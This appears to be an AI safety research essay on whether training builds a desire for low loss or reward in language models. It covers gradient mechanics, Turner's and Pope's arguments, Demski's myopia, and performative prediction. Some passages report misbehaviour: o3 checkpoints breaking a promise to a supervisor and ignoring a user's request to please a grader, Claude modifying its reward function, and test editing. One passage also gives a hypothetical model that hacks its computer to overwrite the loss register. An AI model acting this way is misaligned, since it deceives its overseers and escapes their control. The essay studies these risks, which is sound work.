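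They then trained small transformers on artificial text in which certain tokens had a different successor in every sequence. To predict the successor, a network had to find the token's previous occurrence and copy what came after it. When these tokens were the same throughout training, a two-layer network predicted their successors with over 99% accuracy after the first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer network. A simplified version of the two-layer network learned the ordinary statistics of token pairs first and the copying procedure later. Within that procedure, it learned what to output before it learned where to look.

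Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, come closer to Christiano's question. They derived formulas for the early weights of a transformer that starts from very small random values and learns from natural text. The table shows how the main term in each set of weights grows, with η as the step size:

| Weights | What the main term encodes | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
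|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Which words tend to follow which | η | 2η | 3η |
| Value | Word order combined with wider context | 0 | η² | 3η² |
| Attention | Which earlier words help to predict the next | 0 | 0 | 2η⁴ |

The main term of the attention weights is zero until the third step because it depends on the output and value weights. Once those exist, the gradient can improve predictions by changing which earlier words the network uses, which it could not do at the first step.

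These weights encode only statistics about the text, but the statistics already contain some meaning. In a collection of simple stories, "fish" is associated with "pond" and "lake" because they appear in the same contexts, and "happy" with "sad" and "excited" because similar words come before them. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on these stories for 100 passes. Its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, where uniform guessing among 3,000 words would give about 8.00. The weights still had a similarity above 0.7 to the formulas, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with components that the theory leaves out, also matched the formulas closely early in training but matched them less well later.

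This partly answers Christiano's question about how GPT-3 could start thinking about meanings. Gradient descent could have reached meaning gradually, because statistics about which words occur together are a crude form of it, and each refinement lowers the loss a little more. The formulas cover only early training, so they do not fully explain how GPT-3 gained its abilities. They do show that "nearly present" would have to be defined very loosely for the premise to fit what supervised training builds.

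### The benefit that a desire would have to add

Word associations develop because even a rough version of them improves predictions. A desire for low loss would also have to improve predictions to develop, and training's ability to build new computation does not show that such a desire would. Christiano could point to the gap between reward and task completion in reinforcement learning, but for supervised training, a defender of his view has to name a benefit of the desire beyond those of simply predicting well.

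Suppose that slightly increasing some parameter w would strengthen a desire for accurate prediction. Like any other parameter, w changes only if it affects the tokens' scores. If the desire only leads the network to give the best prediction it already had, w affects no score and its gradient is zero. For example, a network that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. If the desire leaves that probability unchanged, training does not strengthen the desire. If the desire raises the probability to 0.91, the loss falls to 0.094 and training strengthens the desire. If the desire lowers the probability to 0.89 by taking up capacity that other processing needed, the loss rises to 0.117 and training weakens the desire.

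The same test applies to a desire for a low number in the loss register. During ordinary training, the only way to lower that number is to predict well, so this desire would also have to improve the predictions.

When a desire adds no such benefit, Turner's reply about correlates applies, as it did to the red object. Training favours the desire no more than anything else that always accompanies low loss. Low loss on chemistry texts accompanies knowing chemistry and recognising the style of a textbook, and it might also accompany wanting to predict chemistry texts accurately. Two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them, so which one training produces would have to depend on something else, such as which is easier to reach from the starting weights.

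### What could favour a general motive

A defender can answer that most of these correlates are imperfect. Knowledge of chemistry does not help predict sonnets, for example, but aiming at accurate prediction could help with any text. Suppose a narrow habit lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in 10,000, which lowers the average loss by 0.00005. A general process that lowers the loss by 0.001 on every token lowers the average twenty times as much, so training as a whole could reinforce it more strongly.

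Turner conceded something similar about reward in his 2022 essay. If an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each strengthens only its own skills. He added that training would still select just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

The range of text a language model must predict is a good reason to expect it to develop general machinery, but that machinery need not include a motive. A general ability to work out which knowledge applies to a text, and to turn that knowledge into probabilities, would be as widely useful as a desire for accurate prediction. It would also help earlier in training, since even simple word statistics improve on uniform guessing. The desire can help only once the network has different ways to predict and some means of choosing between them.

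The simplicity of a desire for accurate prediction is another possible advantage, since one aim might take fewer parameters than thousands of separate habits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes a similar case for reward-seeking, which is a simple goal and doesn't require the extra reasoning an agent with another goal would need to conclude that it should get reward anyway. But Redwood Research also argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible make a range of related motives plausible too, so simplicity cannot single out the desire for low loss. A network with a simple aim also still needs the knowledge to achieve it, such as knowledge of chemistry to predict chemistry texts.

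The most concrete benefit would come from choices about how to divide the network's limited computation between predicting the next token and keeping information that might help with later ones. In a detective story, for instance, the network might store where the butler was on page five because this could matter on page two hundred. Fixed habits can handle many such choices. But a network that estimated how each option would affect its later accuracy might handle unfamiliar texts better, and gradient descent would then favour that kind of planning. This is a real candidate for the missing benefit, and a stronger one as networks get better at making such estimates.

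The argument supports the claim that a model would want to predict accurately much more than the claim that it would want a low number in the register, and it supports the first claim only in a limited sense. A chess program compares moves by their consequences but has no preference about being switched off. A language model could likewise plan how to use its own computation without having any preference about what happens outside the text. The feature-learning results do not settle whether such planning appears, because they concern statistical patterns in the data and the early steps of training. Researchers would still need to find such planning in a trained network, show that it lowers the loss more than the habits it replaces, and show that it influences what the model does when it is no longer just predicting text.

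## The view that the premise survives inside the network

Turner's reply to Christiano included the restriction that each refinement is local and depends on the weights the input passed through on its way to the output. Supervised learning supplies an exact gradient at the last layer. The restriction concerns what happens to that gradient in the layers below, regardless of who chose the target token.

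### Activation times error

Each unit in a network adds up the outputs of the units below it, called activations, after multiplying each one by a weight. For unit i, the sum is

h_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j

where a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ij is the weight on the connection from j to i. The loss depends on w_ij only through this sum, and the sum changes at the rate a_j as w_ij changes. By the chain rule, a gradient step therefore gives

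change in w_ij = step size × δ_i × a_j

where δ_i, the error signal, is the rate at which the loss would fall if h_i rose. For the scores at the last layer, the error signal is the push y − p. For a unit j further down, backpropagation calculates it from the error signals above:

δ_j = (slope of unit j) × Σ_i w_ij δ_i

The slope is the rate at which the unit's activation rises with its summed input. Only the error signals at the last layer come directly from the target. The existing weights multiply and mix these signals as they pass back through the earlier layers, and at each connection the result is multiplied by the activation the text produced there.

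Suppose a network processes "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, so that the push on "Paris" is 0.99. One unit responds to mentions of France and has an activation of 2. Another responds to mentions of cheese and has an activation of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from the France unit to "Paris" rises by 0.198, and the weight from the cheese unit does not change. A different network might have no unit for France, only one that responds to any question about capitals. Training on the same sentence would strengthen that unit's connection to "Paris", making the network more likely to answer "Paris" when the question is about Germany. The two networks received the same target but learned different things because their units responded to different features of the sentence.

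The same rule holds in full-sized language models. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens* that the gradient of a weight matrix is a combination of a limited number of such products, each pairing an input from the forward calculation with one from the backward calculation. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, one token position contributes the product of two lists of 4,096 numbers, so 8,192 numbers determine its contribution to the change in all 16.8 million weights. The target affects only the list of error signals. The other list contains the activations, which were fixed before the loss was known.

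### Two weights in a row

A network with only two weights shows how much this can matter. Its output is

y = a × b × x

Let the input x be 1 and the correct output be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient steps are then

change in a = step size × (1 − y) × b

change in b = step size × (1 − y) × a

If a and b both start at zero, the output is 0 and the error is 1. The training data include the correct answer, yet neither weight ever moves. Raising both weights together would reduce the loss, but the gradient measures only the effect of changing each weight alone, which here is zero.

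If a starts at 0.1, b begins to move on the first step. Once b is no longer zero, a moves too. With a step size of 0.5, the output develops as follows:

| Starting weights | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.001, b = 0 | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 | 1.000 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

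The top row is the clearest evidence for the computational reading, which limits updates to computation that was present or nearly present. Even perfect information about the answer doesn't help a network that has no path for using it. But the middle row counts against a strict version of that reading. Making the starting weight a hundred times smaller delays success by only 12 steps, because the weights grow by about 50% per step while they are small. Computation can therefore be "nearly present" but too weak to notice from the network's behaviour.

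Randomly initialized networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so most resemble the lower two rows. The two-unit network was able to learn to use a number it had ignored because its output weights were already 0.5 and −0.5.

Exact zeros do arise in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix. Developers want this product to start at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) points out that if both matrices start at zero, their gradients remain zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore usually fill A with random numbers and set only B to zero, which corresponds to starting with a = 0.1 and b = 0.

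Developers could also start with B random and A zero. Either way, the model initially gives the same outputs as the pretrained model, so it makes the same first errors on any given text. Yet the paper finds that in wide models the two choices lead to fundamentally different training dynamics. Since the targets and initial behaviour are identical, the difference must come from the model's weights.

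### Which changes are easy

The neural tangent kernel is a general tool for describing which changes are easy for a network at a given moment. For any two inputs, it multiplies the gradient of the network's output on one by the gradient of its output on the other. The result is how much a small training step on the first input would move the output on the second. Training changes behaviour quickly where the kernel is large, and a small step has no effect where it is zero.

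In the two-weight network with x = 1, the kernel is a² + b². It is zero when both weights are zero, and 0.01 when a is 0.1. In the second case, the first step should move the output by 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005, as the table shows.

Turner refers to the kernel in the footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that explains his wolf and bear example, and adds that it seems to adapt to the task, so that a network learns faster in directions similar to those it has already learned. The two-weight network does this too. By the end of training, both weights are close to 1 and the kernel is close to 2, which makes the output about 200 times as responsive as at the start.

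The less the kernel changes during training, the more it limits what training can build. It stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small steps, and it may also be fairly stable in fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and a simplified version of it whose kernel never changes. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), earlier research by Ren and Sutherland supports a weaker assumption for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. To the extent that this holds, pretraining has already determined which behaviours a modest amount of fine-tuning can easily produce.

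Pretraining is different from light fine-tuning. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) cites a series of results showing that neural networks' success relies critically on kinds of learning that kernel approximations leave out. A network that learns new features changes its own kernel, so a change that was hard at the start may be easy a million steps later. The computational reading therefore gives a firmer limit for light fine-tuning than for pretraining, the stage in Christiano's GPT-3 example.

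### From the maze to the loss register

We can infer little about any particular motive from a limit on easy changes until we know which computations the updates strengthen. Turner tried to work this out for reward with a maze example, in which the updates have to build features for exits and walls but not for the reward register.

The activation-times-error rule makes this precise. Suppose an agent faces two mazes, one with an exit on its right and one with a wall there. It turns right half the time in each, earning 1 for reaching the exit and −1 for hitting the wall. If it turns right in both, the pushes on the score for "right" are 0.5 and −0.5. Three kinds of unit might feed into that score:

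| Unit | Activation at the exit | Activation at the wall | Change in its weight, step size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit detector | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wall detector | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reader of the reward register | r | r | 0 |

The register holds the same number r in both mazes when the agent decides, because the reward arrives only after the turn. Reading the register cannot help the agent decide, so the two changes to that weight cancel out. The error signals also travel further down the network. A unit that weakly favours turning right becomes more active at exits and less active at walls, so a rough detector gradually improves.

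Although the argument rules out reading the register, the network could still predict what the register will hold. A unit that predicted whether a right turn would earn a reward could have the same activations as the exit detector, in which case its weight would grow by the same 0.5. Turner answered a similar worry about the trash-collecting robot. If the robot works in a blue room, it always sees a blue wall after putting trash away, so a thought about blue walls would be strengthened as readily as a thought about reward. He asked why anyone would expect the robot to have either thought in the first place. This reply is good for a network that starts with no concept of reward, but weaker for a language model trained on millions of documents that mention rewards.

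The same reasoning applies to text as to the maze. When a model processes "The capital of France is", the update strengthens connections from whatever was active, such as units that respond to France or to capitals. The loss on "Paris" does not exist at that point, because it depends on the probability the model is about to give and on a token it has not processed. Trainers also usually average the loss over many texts before recording it, so the number in the register depends only slightly on any one prediction. No unit in the network receives that number as input, and reading it would not help the model choose between "Paris" and "Lyon".

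Christiano agreed about the register in his comment on Turner's *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, but he acknowledged that a model could still change the learning process itself by intervening in the physical world.

The computational reading gives much weaker grounds for ruling out a desire for accurate prediction, because the network probably already computes part of what that desire would need, something close to its expected loss. After "The coin came up", the network should divide most of the probability between "heads" and "tails", which gives an expected loss of about 0.69. After "The capital of France is", it should concentrate the probability much more. Getting both right requires features that track how predictable the next token is, and cross-entropy training strengthens these features because they help to set the probabilities. They correspond to the unit that predicts reward in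 the maze. A network can have such features without wanting the loss to be low, just as a weather forecaster can know that tomorrow is hard to predict without wishing for steadier weather.

### What remains after the 2022 edit

In November 2022, Turner edited his essay to withdraw the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that led up to it. This changed how much he could conclude from the way updates work. He explained in a comment that the old emphasis was probably often about right but "imprecise/wrong" as a general account. The essay now describes reward as creating entirely new lines of thought. For example, a person who has eaten too much might learn not to buy pizza when nearly full, even though that thought played no part in the decision to buy it.

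The edit is consistent with the activation-times-error rule. Under that rule, each weight changes in proportion to an activation that was present, but many such changes together can produce a computation the network did not perform before, as happened when the two-unit network began to use the first number. The rule for single weights therefore does not imply the old claim that training can only strengthen thoughts the model already has.

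The surviving claim is that some changes come more easily than others and therefore tend to come first. Turner's forecast about reward already had this form. He expected intelligent agents to acquire a secondary, relatively weak desire for reward, because training would build computations about reward only after others, such as those for putting trash away. Applied to language models, the claim suggests that knowledge of words and facts should develop well before any desire for accurate prediction. It gives no reason to think that such a desire could never develop, and it leaves open how strong the desire would become over a long training run.

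Turner extended the revised view to supervised learning in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He argues that a loss function need not resemble the goals of the network it shapes, just as a sculptor's chisel need not look like the statue. Reward and loss both supply a sequence of gradients, and he wants researchers to predict a model's aims from how those gradients change it.

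Turner contrasts this with the simpler view that training optimises the network for low loss, which is close to Christiano's starting point. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compares the simpler view to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's to quantum mechanics, which describes the underlying process more accurately but is harder to reason with. The comparison is fair, because Newtonian mechanics answers most practical questions correctly and Turner still has to show that the desire for low loss is a case where the simpler view fails.

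### Pope's dark room

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope responded to a podcast in which Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety writer, argued that advanced AI is almost certain to end humanity. Pope wrote that predicting human text is something GPT models do, not something they want to do. His evidence was the human brain, which is extensively optimised to predict what a person will see next. If such training produced a desire for accurate prediction, people should want to sit in dark rooms, where their visual predictions would almost never be wrong, but hardly anyone does.

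Pope also gave the example of water, which lowers its gravitational potential energy by flowing downhill but does not dig lakebeds deeper to lower it further. This shows that a process can reliably minimise a quantity without wanting to. The example is less informative about language models because, unlike water, they can describe and compare plans.

Pope's most direct evidence is his claim that when a prompt tells a GPT model it can influence which texts go into its future training data, the model picks texts that suit the character the prompt has given it, not simply the most predictable ones. He described no experiment behind this claim, and it bears only on a desire for accurate future predictions, which might well lead a model to choose easy texts. A model that wanted only to predict the next token accurately would answer in character, just as a model with no desire would, because the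 character's answer is the most likely continuation of the prompt.

The brain comparison depends on a view that Pope described later in 2023 on the podcast AXRP. He said the brain learns mostly by predicting its sensory input, with a small amount of reinforcement learning to steer the result in useful directions. Modern language models combine the two in a similar way, and he said that whatever goals GPT-4 has, minimising predictive loss is not among them unless someone prompts it very strangely. But this view also suggests another reason why people don't seek out empty dark rooms. The rewards and penalties that come from food, company and pain may outweigh any weaker preference that prediction instils. A language model fresh from pretraining has had no rewards that could outweigh such a preference.

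A commenter on Pope's essay objected that people do sometimes want their surroundings to be more predictable. They gave the example of a high-school history class where the many simultaneous conversations had greatly bothered them. They also suggested that people seek a balance, since too much predictability is boring and too little is overwhelming, especially for autistic people.

Pope then added a note that he had slightly overclaimed about humans. Some of the brain's reward functions take the brain's own activity as input, and some of that activity may correlate with how predictable the surroundings look. Credit assignment in people is also imperfect, so a person may come to dislike unpredictability for its own sake if something unpleasant often follows unpredictable scenes. He still thought that people rarely care much about how accurately they predict what they see over the long run,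 and that this counts against the idea that training for prediction produces a desire to predict well.

Both routes he conceded depend on reward. They are a reason to watch for a preference for predictability in models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, but they do not show that prediction error alone could create one. Boredom fits his original point better than it fits the objection, because someone who wanted accurate predictions above all would have no reason to tire of a predictable room.

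Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had a different worry. In what he called a wild guess, Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that meet its definition of a human but are much easier to predict. An AI that valued accurate prediction might study real people more closely, whereas one with this liking would prefer a world with fewer people and more of these substitutes. The fitting comparison would therefore be whether people like things that are visually easy to predict, and the reader thought that even this would be weaker evidence about GPT models, because so much else goes into human reinforcement learning.

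The update rule has no obvious way to produce this liking. A token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99 receives a push of only 0.01, so cross-entropy training changes the model least on the texts it predicts best. The robot's button presses, by contrast, strengthened whatever led up to a success. The liking would have to arise as a side effect of features that the network built while those texts were still hard to predict, and Yudkowsky did not explain how that would happen when he made his guess.

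## The view that prediction leaves less room for a desire for low loss than reinforcement does for a desire for reward

The third position reverses the comparison. It holds that if reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce a desire for reward, prediction is even less likely to produce a desire for low loss, because that desire would have fewer chances to improve the model's results. No one has published this argument in full. Its parts come from two 2019 essays by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Christiano's comments on imitation, and a 2025 change in Turner's view. The combined argument goes further than any of the three did, and Demski warned that his part was not a direct argument against trained models having goals of their own.

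### Why prediction gets its gradient "for free"

A learner can improve only if its feedback gives it a direction to change in. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that prediction gets this direction "for free". If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast should have been higher. The forecaster doesn't need to try other forecasts to learn this, because being closer to what happened is better by definition.

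Learning to act is harder. Demski gives the example of a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter and must decide whether to reward or punish its chief executive. The company may not know which decisions produced the money, or how much other decisions would have earned. He calls this difference the gradient gap, and he labels this part of the essay intuitive and conjectural.

Policy gradients get round the problem by using the reward for a finished answer to raise the probability of everything the model wrote on the way to it, including sentences that didn't help. This is like paying a chief executive a fixed fraction of whatever the company earns. It sometimes rewards bad decisions, but the mistakes cancel out over many quarters if similar situations keep coming back.

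Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and half of its attempts include a sentence about what the grader wants. With or without the sentence, half of the attempts succeed. Each success raises the sentence's log-odds by half the step size if the attempt included it, and lowers them by the same amount if it didn't. The average change is zero, but with a step size of 0.01, random drift over 10,000 attempts will typically move the sentence's probability from 50% to about 59% or 41%. If attempts with the sentence succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, the same amount of training raises its probability to about 87%.

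So accidental credit is fairly weak, and it is as likely to discourage the sentence as to encourage it. The larger effect occurs only if the sentence is useful. Under teacher forcing the model writes nothing of its own, so neither effect can occur.

The contrast between prediction and reinforcement disappears for thoughts that stay inside the network, because both kinds of training send gradients back through the same weights. A coarse reward reinforces every sentence that accompanied a success, but not every activation that did.

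### Text that the model cannot change

Demski's other essay, *Partial Agency*, is about myopic learners, which improve each answer by itself and ignore its effect on later ones. If a model's outputs could change the text that it has to predict later, a small change in its parameters would change the loss by

effect through the predictions + effect through the text

In pretraining the second term is zero, because the model's outputs don't change the text it is trained on. Even if it weren't zero, an ordinary supervised update would leave it out, because the update treats each batch of text as fixed.

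Suppose the best prediction for one token has a loss of 0.69, and the token after it is hard to predict, with a loss of 2.30. Another answer to the first token would cost slightly more, but it would make the second token easier if the model could influence the text:

| | Loss on first token | Loss on second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.99 |
| Steering answer, fixed text | 0.80 | 2.30 | 3.10 |
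| Steering answer, text responds | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

Only the first two rows can occur in pretraining, so steering increases the loss and has no benefit. Demski argues that supervised training would tend to discourage steering even in the third row. The large gain comes on the second token, where the gradient strengthens whatever predicted that token well, but not the answer that made it easy to predict. The extra loss of 0.11 on the first token produces a gradient that makes that answer less likely.

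Steering could still develop by luck, if the same parts of the network both steered the text toward an easier token and exploited that token. Demski thinks this would be fragile, because other parts could exploit the token equally well without incurring the extra loss from steering, and could eventually replace the parts that steer. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can strengthen steering directly.

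This fits Christiano's remark that the physical record of the loss has no special significance under imitation. He thought the record matters most when the loss depends on the reward an action produces or on the action's measured consequences. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can edit the tests, and the edit raises its reward the first time it happens. A model trained to predict a transcript in which a programmer edits the tests gains from the edit only by predicting it correctly, because the edit doesn't change how the model's own loss is calculated.

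### From a known concept to a motive

In 2022, Turner expected a desire for reward to stay secondary, partly because an agent early in reinforcement learning would not yet know about reward. He gave up this argument in 2025 because he had been picturing a robot that learns from scratch rather than a language model that has already read about reward. If the model already has thoughts about reward, reinforcement can strengthen them, by the reasoning of his original essay.

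He had two other reasons for considering a reward optimizer more likely than before. First, models may learn from pretraining text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may act on this stereotype once they regard themselves as clever AIs. Second, he had come to think that giving a model chosen priorities is much easier than he had expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward by telling or training it to.

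On this account, supervised training gives a model the idea of reward, and reinforcement may turn that idea into a motive. A model will also learn about loss from pretraining texts. But thinking about the grader can raise the reward wherever the grader's standard differs from the task, while thinking about the loss lowers it only if doing so improves a prediction. Knowing that the training penalty is cross-entropy is little help in predicting the next step of a recipe.

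There is evidence that thoughts about graders do affect what models do after reinforcement learning. Besides their tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues gave checkpoints of o3 a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could finish only by breaking the promise. They first fine-tuned the checkpoints on invented documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

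| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also describe an Anthropic result for Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If the representation raises the reward, policy gradients would tend to strengthen it. Nobody has shown that a desire for low loss has a comparable benefit.

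Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer, and he has published criteria for deciding whether he is wrong. Someone would have to publish a result about a system that meets all of these conditions:

- When the two conflict, it chooses a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The preference comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on demonstrations of doing so.
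- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Finding an unintended way to pass the tests would not count, because Turner regards this as gaming the task's specification. To support his prediction, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

His second prediction is about where such a preference would come from. To refute it, a result would have to meet the first set of criteria, and researchers would also have to do one of three things: replicate the result in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after they remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or give a credible analysis tracing it to reinforcement learning alone. If a result met only the first set, the idea could still have come from pretraining.

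The promise-breaking result doesn't meet the first set, because the model broke its promise to finish the task and did not tamper with the reward. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, and the model ignored the request because metadata in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers. But Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how common such choices are.

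A comment in *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim fails even for the simple policy gradient methods he had in mind. Such a method can train a network that contains its own learning algorithm, and that inner algorithm may optimise reward. We would then learn little about what the trained network optimises for by looking at what the outer method computes.

### A motive that changes no prediction

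The same possibility limits the argument about prediction. Demski says that a myopic training process could produce a network containing an optimiser that gives myopic answers on the training data but has less myopic values. Fixed targets give those values no advantage, but training will not remove a desire that changes no prediction, because its gradient is zero. The inverted argument therefore concerns how likely training is to build the desire, and gives no reassurance if the desire arises as a side effect of something else.

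In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, described a model that wants a low number in the loss register. It would answer questions well until it understood its situation. Then it might output a string that exploited a software flaw, letting it take over the computer and overwrite the number.

Another commenter agreed that this was possible but would have been very surprised to see it. He expected training to produce goals that are simple and easy to define from the model's inputs. For instance, evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would have required a complicated understanding of the world. Wei Dai replied that with varied enough data, a simpler goal would not do as well as caring about the register, so continued training might eventually produce a model that cares about the register.

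A third commenter suggested that a model could start out with the goal of giving accurate answers, then learn that a place in memory stores the answer the trainers expect, and that this answer always matches the accurate one. Its goal might then shift partly or wholly to the stored answer. Mistakes in the stored answers would make this more likely, since those answers would fit the training signal better than the truth does.

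This last point is weaker for text prediction than for answering questions. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a model that aims at the truth will do worse than one that aims at the label. But if a web page contains a spelling mistake, the mistake is what comes next, so a model that aims to predict the page correctly would not improve its predictions by caring about the memory. The shift could still happen, but the commenter's mechanism then relies entirely on the two goals being indistinguishable in training.

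### Preparing for later tokens

In one respect, pretraining does train a network for more than predicting the next token. In a transformer, attention lets the processing at one token use numbers computed at earlier tokens. The gradient from the loss on the fiftieth token can therefore flow back to the processing at the tenth. This could train the network to compute something there that is useless for predicting the eleventh token but helps predict the fiftieth.

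Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained some networks without letting gradients pass from later positions to earlier ones. These networks could still use the numbers computed at earlier positions, but later losses no longer trained the earlier processing to prepare those numbers.

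They first used an artificial task in which the correct answer was sometimes a sum of ten terms, one for each of the ten previous inputs. A small network can do this well if it calculates each term as its input arrives and adds them up later. When 30% of the answers were sums, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003. With the gradients cut, the loss was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a network would get by always answering zero. So transformers learn to prepare for later tokens when the task requires it.

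The difference was much smaller for natural text. They trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages:

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Gradients between positions cut | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Cutting the gradients lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%. The researchers also trained a network that received the ordinary network's earlier numbers and had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens only slightly reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on the current one. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. However, in tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

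Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with the gradients cut, which means that cutting the gradients reduced the typical probability of the correct token by more than half. The models learned simple syntax about equally well either way. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Rofin and colleagues cut the gradients at a later point in the attention calculation, which also prevents later losses from training some of the weights that carry information between positions.

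Pre-caching is also different from predicting several tokens ahead. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to predicting several tokens ahead. They took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether a simple probe could read future tokens from the internal states of three models. In ordinary text, accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no longer clearly better than guessing from overall token frequencies. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network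 of connected points also prepared for distant ones.

These results support the suggestion that a network might learn to divide its computation between the present token and later ones, as in the example of the butler in the detective story. They make the defender's missing benefit more plausible for accurate prediction, especially in large models and on tasks that require planning. But pre-caching prepares better predictions of a fixed text. It gives the network no reason to prefer one continuation over another, and it has no connection to the loss register.

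### When predictions change the data

Some predictions do affect later data. A recommender system that predicts which articles people will click can improve either by predicting more accurately or by showing articles that make people's tastes easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated which training methods lead a system to do the second.

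Their simplest test used a predictor consisting of two numbers, one for each of two random quantities. Both quantities averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each under squared error loss. But if the predictor gave more than 0.5 for the second quantity, the first did not vary at the next step. Suppose both quantities normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives a total average squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second raises its error to about 1.25, but the error on the first falls to zero, so the total is about 1.25.

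Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned this trick, as Demski's argument suggests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many predictors in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the step size. With large populations, the predictors often learned to steer. The gradient at each step still favoured zero, but predictors that happened to be above 0.5 got better results and were copied more often.

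In a second test, an agent played a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 immediately and raised it by 1 at the next step. An agent trained by policy gradients that counted only the immediate reward learned not to cooperate, but adding population-based training often reversed this. Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed without any outer selection, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even though it too counted only the immediate reward. Its previous action usually matched its current one, so it wrongly attributed the benefit of its previous cooperation to its current cooperation.

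Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned by supervised training. The simulation assumed that showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and that users returned more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more. Above 60% accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers tried to prevent steering by moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from its own influence. This worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

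A predictor made of two numbers can't want anything, so the first test is evidence about behaviour but provides little evidence about motives. It does show that an outer selection process can reward a predictor's effect on the data, which the individual gradient steps don't account for. Under that selection, a larger model could acquire a habit, or it could acquire a goal about more than the current prediction.

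Researchers now study such feedback as performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the data as D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) explains that a model can be stable (roughly, robust to the shift it causes) without performing best once its influence on the data is counted. To find the best model by gradient descent, trainers would have to account for how the model's parameters affect the loss by changing the data, which ordinary supervised training omits.

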